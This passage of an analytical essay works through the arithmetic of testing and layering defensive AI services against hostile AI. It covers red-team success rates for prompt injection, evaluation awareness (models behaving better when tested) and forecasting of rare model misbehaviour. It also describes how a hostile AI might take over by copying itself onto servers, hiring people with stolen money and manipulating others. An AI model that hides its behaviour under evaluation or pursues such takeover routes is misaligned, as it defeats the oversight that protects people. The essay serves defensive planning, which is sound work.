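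Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a reasonable person should believe after a long period without failure. Suppose that, before testing, every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n clean attempts, the chance that the next N attempts also fail is

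(n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

If N equals n, this is about one half, so a defence that has survived a million attempts has only about an even chance of surviving a million more. For a 99% chance, the tests must outnumber the future attempts by about 99 to one. This is a third of what the 3/n rule requires, but still far more tests than most defenders can run.

Someone with good reasons to trust the defence before testing it would need fewer tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including good development methods, experience with similar systems and mathematical proof, but doubted that any of them could support a claimed failure rate as low as 10^-9. A proof, for instance, covers only what is in the specification, which may omit the situation that causes the failure. A realistic number of tests could convince someone of an extremely low failure rate only if they were nearly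 convinced of it beforehand.

This is a serious obstacle, but it affects some AI defences less than aircraft, because a company can attack thousands of copies of an AI model at once. Three hundred million automated attempts at one cent each would cost $3 million, which is affordable if the alternative is a catastrophe. Making those attempts different enough from one another is difficult. If they consist of a thousand techniques repeated 300,000 times each, they may provide little more evidence than a thousand tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% instead of one in 100 million.

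### When the testers are not the attackers

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test attempts resemble the real ones. For a defence against chance events, engineers can often record real operating conditions and reproduce them. But attackers can try something no tester thought of, and they gain by doing so.

The measured failure rate can depend heavily on the tester. OpenAI compared its automated tester, GPT-Red, with human testers in a set of prompt injection scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans found one in 13%. The human results alone would have made the model look far more secure than it was. A better tester than GPT-Red might have succeeded in more than 84%.

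A small difference between the attempts testers make and those attackers make can invalidate even a very large test. Suppose a defence is perfect except against one technique, which always works. The technique makes up one in a billion of the testers' attempts but one in a thousand of the attackers'. Three hundred million tests have a 74% chance of missing it. If they do miss it, the 3/n rule would put p below 10^-8. The attackers' p is 0.001, so they have a 63% chance of getting through within a thousand attempts.

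OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, does not establish reliability across settings. One complication it mentions is *evaluation awareness*, meaning that a model may recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests for this reason, passing any number of them is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

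Testing by skilled attackers is more informative than testing by unskilled ones, and organisations can pay outsiders for each flaw they report. A defence that many capable people have failed to break for years deserves more confidence than a new one. But their failure is evidence only about the attackers who tried and the tools they had. If attackers gain access to a much better AI model, the defenders have to start collecting evidence again.

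### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can run fewer tests if they measure how close the defence came to failing in each one. A test normally records only success or failure, so a thousand clean tests look the same whether each had a one in 2,000 or a one in two billion chance of failing. Testers can often learn more from each test of an AI model. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, so someone with access to those probabilities can calculate that a specific harmful answer had, say, a one in a million chance of appearing, without having to generate a million answers.

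In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a specified unwanted behaviour, such as helping with the synthesis of a dangerous chemical. They found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could use a small set to forecast what would happen in sets up to a thousand times larger.

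As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. This chance rises tenfold each time the number of queries does. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of ten million queries will have a one in ten chance.

The tester has probably not seen any failures. If the other queries follow the same pattern (the second-riskiest has half the maximum probability, the third-riskiest a third, and so on), asking each of the 10,000 queries once has only about a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour. Asking ten million would produce it between one and two times on average. Applying the 3/n rule to 10,000 clean tests would give only an upper limit of about 3,000 failures in ten million. The forecast is much more precise because it uses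 information that a count of failures doesn't include.

A thousandfold extrapolation from 300,000 attempts is less trustworthy than directly testing 300 million, because the pattern may break somewhere beyond the data. A forecaster could check it at ten or a hundred times the original size, but nobody has yet tested the range that matters most. Any error in the trend also grows as the extrapolation extends further. If the maximum in the example actually rose fifteenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of ten million would have about a one in three chance of producing the behaviour instead of one in ten.

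Finding examples of very rare failures, so that developers can study and correct them, still takes a lot of computation. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for making a model produce realistic examples of an unwanted behaviour more often than it normally would. No training method from earlier research beat a simple baseline, which samples responses until it has collected genuine examples of the behaviour and then trains a copy of the model on them. If the behaviour occurs once in 100 million responses, the baseline has to sample about 100 million responses on average to collect each example.

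Jones and colleagues' approach is most useful for estimating how often ordinary use will go wrong, because a developer can test a sample of the queries that users will send. Attackers instead look for the riskiest queries, so one who searches well may need only a hundred attempts to find a query that ordinary users would send once in ten million. A defender could use the forecast to estimate how bad that query might be, but would still have to guess how quickly an attacker will find it.

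## What the arithmetic demands of defensive AI services

The most direct argument that bounded AI services could protect the world from hostile AI is in Drexler's 2019 report. It concludes that a well-prepared world with enough superintelligent-level security (far beyond human ability) need not fall to superintelligent agents that appear later, even if those agents do not share human values. The argument has four premises:

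1. Powerful superintelligent-level capabilities can come before AGI agents.
2. People could use those capabilities to strengthen defensive stability.
3. Preparation that nobody opposes makes strong defensive capabilities possible.
4. Strong defensive capabilities can constrain problematic agents.

The rest of the report supports the first premise by arguing that researchers can automate AI development step by step, and that no step requires an agent with goals of its own. The third premise is about having a head start. Bostrom defined a "superpower" as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. Drexler argues that if the rest of the world already has services at a superintelligent level, a new superintelligence has no superpowers.

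Drexler sketches four steps towards such a world. Superintelligent-level teams first compete in simulation, with a red team designing attacks and a blue team designing defences, until the defences win with "an ample margin of safety". The simulations should give the attackers better technology and the defenders far more resources. People then build the winning defences before anyone needs them. After that, continuous surveillance sets an upper limit on the physical capabilities of potentially dangerous actors, and security services step in when they see a threat. The surveillance could be narrower than Bostrom's Panopticon because it looks for the physical means of attack, but he doesn't say how much narrower.

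He calls this an abstract sketch that raises more questions than it can explore, and he gives no failure rate or number of attackers. The third premise seems the weakest. His own report warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and those agents might appear while the defenders are still preparing. The red team would also have to work out, at least on paper, nearly every technically feasible attack, because a margin of safety against known attacks may give no protection against one the team missed.

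Drexler adds in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) that the concept of "defense-dominant technologies" is misleading because it assumes that attackers and defenders deploy on roughly the same scale, whereas he expects AI to make enormous differences in scale possible. This is a good point about attacks that depend on quantity, such as drone swarms. Greater scale helps much less against an attack that exploits a flaw in the defence's design, because every copy has the same flaw. As a partial answer, his essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes systems of diverse competitors, critics and monitors, which can be trustworthy without any single component being critical. This works only if the components rarely fail together.

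### One specification

Suppose 1,000 new attackers a year have the means and motive to do irreversible harm. Each keeps trying until they succeed or the police arrest them, and 10% of failed attempts lead to arrest. The defenders accept a 1% chance that any attack succeeds in a century. These are round numbers, not estimates of a real threat.

1. A century brings 100,000 attackers.
2. With a 10% chance of arrest after each failure, an attacker makes about ten attempts, so N is about one million.
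3. The tolerable p is 0.01 divided by one million, or 10^-8.

Four independent layers that each fail 1% of the time would meet this target exactly. But if 5% of each layer's failures disable all four layers at once, p is about 5 × 10^-4 under the beta-factor model. The expected number of successful attacks in a century then rises from 0.01 to about 500, and the defenders use up the century's allowed risk in less than a day.

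The next table starts from this defence and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Expected successes per century, layers independent | Expected successes per century, 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 500 |
| Attackers fall from 1,000 to 10 a year | 0.0001 | 5 |
| Chance of arrest rises from 10% to 50% | 0.002 | 100 |
| Layers increase from four to eight | 10^-10 | 500 |
| Shared part falls from 5% to 0.5% | No change | 50 |
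| Defenders close shared flaws ten times faster | No change | 50 |

Adding layers is the best change in the left-hand column but useless in the right-hand one, so a designer who doesn't know which column applies should first work on the part the layers share.

Reducing the number of attackers helps in both columns. With ten attackers a year, the tolerable p rises from 10^-8 to 10^-6, which three independent layers would meet. Raising the chance of arrest helps less, since even certain arrest after the first failure would leave about 50 successes in the right-hand column.

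No single change in the table reduces the expected number in the right-hand column to 0.01. Making every change except adding layers would just achieve this, because together they reduce the number by a factor of 50,000 (100 × 5 × 10 × 10). Defensive services could therefore meet the specification even if none of them were close to perfect, but they would need help from the police and from people who control access to dangerous technology.

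### Learning from near misses

The last row of the table assumes that shared failures come from flaws that persist until somebody fixes them. When the harm is irreversible, defenders need to find each flaw before an attacker succeeds. Their best warning is a near miss, an attempt that beats some layers but fails against another.

Suppose that one shared flaw appears each year, that attackers always find it eventually, and that defenders fix it immediately after the first near miss or successful attack. If near misses outnumber successful attacks nine to one, then over a century defenders will learn of an average of 90 flaws from near misses and ten from catastrophes. To keep the expected number of catastrophes over that century to 0.01, near misses would have to outnumber successful attacks by about 10,000 to one.

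Defenders can achieve this ratio only if a flaw that defeats most of the layers almost never defeats the last one. The last layer should therefore work completely differently from the others. If the first three are AI models that screen requests, for example, the fourth could be a physical limit on how much of a material anyone can obtain. Defenders also have to notice near misses, so each layer should record the attempts it stops and report which earlier layers let them through.

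### Outages

A service that is available 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. If those outages take down the whole defence and let requests through unchecked, even attackers who strike at random will succeed about 100 times in a century. To keep p at 10^-8, the defence could be down for only about 0.3 seconds a year.

Attackers can do much better than strike at random. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the freedom to choose when to strike as one of their advantages. An attacker who can tell when the defence is down, and can wait, needs only one outage.

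Outages matter less if the four layers go down at different times. Against attackers who strike at random times, an extra 53 minutes of downtime a year for each layer raises p by only about 4%. But an attacker who waits until one layer is down has to beat only the other three, so p rises to 10^-6. If every attacker did this, we would expect about one successful attack per century, and the chance of at least one in a century would be 63%.

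One remedy is to hold requests while the service that checks them is down, but some are too urgent to wait. A laboratory can usually wait an hour for a DNA order, but an emergency ward can't wait that long for patient records. Defensive software can also cause outages. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers, grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many sectors.

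Lohn sees this need for reliability as a disadvantage for defenders, because they can't restart their systems to install every improvement, whereas attackers can often tolerate tools that sometimes fail. AI may help defenders test updates before installing them. Defenders could also update one layer at a time, so that a faulty update disables only that layer, although this gives attackers longer to exploit the flaws the update was meant to fix.

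### False alarms

The specification implies about 27 attempts a day. Suppose ten of them pass through one service, which screens a billion requests a day and wrongly flags one legitimate request in 10,000. The service would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. Even if it flagged all ten attempts, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the service needs about 2,100 people working eight hours a day. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag at most one legitimate request in 100 million. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument about network intrusion detection. He pointed out that when attacks are rare, a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how few false alarms it raises.

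Defenders could make the service less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks. AI that investigates alerts would help more, and Lohn adds that it could examine data that security teams now throw away to avoid being overwhelmed. An AI investigator that dismissed 99.9% of the false alarms would leave about 100 false alarms a day. Roughly one in eleven of the remaining alarms would then be real, and a small team could check them all.

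The investigator will also dismiss some real attacks. If it wrongly dismisses 1% of them in a layer that already misses 1%, the layer's failure rate roughly doubles. If this happens in all four layers, p rises about sixteenfold, even if the layers' mistakes are independent. If all four use the same investigator, its mistakes become a new source of shared failure. Attackers could try to deceive it directly. According to Lohn, more advanced AI models have historically been harder to secure, because more complicated inputs and decisions give attackers more ways to mislead them.

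False alarms can also reduce the number of arrests. A service can block every suspicious request automatically, but the police can't catch anyone unless somebody follows up the alarm. If false alarms take up so much time that investigators follow up only a tenth as many real attacks, the chance of arrest per attempt falls from 10% to 1%. Each attacker then makes about 100 attempts instead of ten, and the tolerable p falls to 10^-9.

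### Defenders who have to obey the law

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025), the first objection to relying on defensive AI is that it has to obey the law, because its operators are liable for what it does. An AI system trying to take over, by contrast, could copy itself onto any server it can break into, hire people with stolen money and manipulate others into helping.

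Barten and Martin consider the legal forms a defensive AI could take. A private security company has few powers outside its clients' own systems. The police can act only within their territory and only after someone has broken a law, so they might never get the chance to stop a takeover achieved through persuasion alone. An army or a secret service can operate abroad but risks starting a war. The remaining option, an AI that performs the functions of a state, would need either reliable political control or its own democratic mandate.

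The objection is weaker against many of the services in the specification. A service that screens DNA orders or repairs software works with the owner's permission, and breaking the law wouldn't help it much. Legal limits matter more for arrests. Suppose that half of the 100,000 attackers live where the police can't reach them, and each make 100 attempts before giving up. N rises from one million to 5.5 million, and the tolerable p falls to about 1.8 × 10^-9. This tightens the target only about as much as a fivefold increase in the number of attackers would.

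The law also gives defenders some advantages, among which Barten and Martin mention legitimate funding, staff, public credibility and cooperation with the authorities. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers too, though Barten and Martin warn that looser rules could themselves be dangerous.

Their second objection, the *single domain theorem*, is that if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails however strong it is elsewhere. The domains could include biological weapons, computer networks and the manipulation of people. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring attackers today and computer security as moderately favouring them, but describe these ratings as speculative.

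An attacker has to beat every layer of defence in a domain but can choose which domain to attack. Suppose that p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is 10^-12 in four domains and 10^-4 in a fifth. If all one million attempts go to the fifth, about 100 will succeed. Defences therefore need to meet the target of 10^-8 in every domain where a success would be irreversible. Until they do, spending more on a domain that already meets the target is largely wasted.

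Seth Herd, commenting on the essay, thinks that defences like these could work against roughly human-level AI, but not against AI that is far better than humans at inventing and strategising. He expects them to provide months or years of extra safety, which he thinks could still be crucial. In the specification's terms, the more capable AI could find attacks that beat every layer, so p would be close to 1 and adding layers of the same kind would make little difference. Drexler would presumably reply that the defenders would have superintelligent-level services too, so the disagreement is again about whether they can prepare in time.

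### Why one balance is not enough

Lohn doubts that defining a single balance between offence and defence in computer conflict is feasible or even desirable. The balance could refer to how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, or how likely a war is to start, and these can change independently. He also finds that AI will probably help attackers in some respects and defenders in others.

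The answer depends on who is attacking whom, and why. A defence that makes a power grid harder to destroy may do nothing to stop the theft of its customers' data. Improving one defence can also make a different attack more attractive. For example, a state might hold back from releasing a contagious pathogen because the disease would spread to its own people. If the state develops a vaccine and gives it only to them, it has less reason to hold back. The vaccine would lower p for an attack on that country but increase the number of attempts against everyone else.

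A specification for a defensive service has to say which attackers it is meant to stop, what harm it should prevent and whom it protects. Its writers should also consider what attackers will do if the service works. Services that would protect every likely victim, such as worldwide outbreak detection, seem less likely to redirect attacks towards other victims than services that protect only one country.

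### Advantages that defenders can use

Defenders control the terrain more completely in computer conflict than on land. Lohn notes that they decide which systems connect, who has access and which software to use. They can change these settings at any time, so an attacker who has spent months getting into a network may lose access just when it matters. AI could also help developers write more software with mathematical proofs of its security. Drexler noted in 2019 that practical operating systems with such proofs already existed. Within the limits of its specification, a proof can rule out whole classes of flaws, including shared ones.

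Defenders can also run larger AI models inside their own networks than intruders can. They can scan a gigabyte of software for flaws on powerful local computers, whereas an intruder would risk detection by scanning it there or sending it elsewhere. Lohn adds that this advantage disappears when attackers can work on their own computers, for example by studying open-source software.

Developers can increase the advantage by giving defenders a new model before they release it to everyone else. Suppose the model can find 1,000 flaws and defenders close half of those remaining each week. After an eight-week head start, about four are left. If they close half each month instead, about 280 are left. The value of early access depends heavily on how fast defenders can install repairs. Lohn says this is often much slower than it needs to be.

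A defensive AI may leave gaps even if it is better than the attacker's AI. In an example from Lohn, a superior defensive AI finds and blocks a million techniques, while an inferior attacking AI finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of having missed any given one, the chance of at least one gap is 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require the defender to miss only about one in 100,000 of the techniques that the attacker finds. But if the superior AI finds everything the inferior one does, there is no gap. A useful test of a defensive model would measure how often weaker models find attacks that it missed.

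Defenders can also pool what they learn. Lohn argues that this is harder for attackers, because defenders can see and block any technique shared on a forum or in a hacking tool. Exceptions include hardware flaws, which are difficult to repair even after everyone knows about them. More attempts also give defenders more chances to trace an attacker, which makes arrest more likely. When the harm is irreversible, though, pooled learning helps only if the first attack defenders learn from is one that failed.

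### When the harm is recoverable

The same defence looks much better if people can repair the harm. With 10,000 attempts a year and a p of 5 × 10^-4, about five attacks succeed each year. If each takes 500 hours to repair, repairs take 2,500 hours a year, which is less than two people's full-time work. A team of ten with 18,000 hours a year for repairs could keep up as long as p stayed below 0.36%, which is 360,000 times the limit for irreversible harm. Two of the layers would be enough to keep p below that level, even if 5% of their failures were shared.

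Outages can still be a problem. If 1,000 attackers wait for the same gap in the defence and succeed together, they create 500,000 hours of repair work, which would take the team almost 28 years. A service that defends against recoverable harm therefore needs a limit on how many systems one outage can expose, as well as enough repair capacity for an average year.

The two specifications can be combined by limiting what a successful attack can do. The defence with shared failures lets through about 500 attacks in a century. If at most one success in 50,000 does irreversible harm, the expected number of irreversible failures is at most 0.01, and the defence meets the original 1% budget without improving p. That ratio would be much harder to reach for attacks using a contagious pathogen than for attacks on a hospital's computers, because a successful release can kill people before anyone can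 respond.
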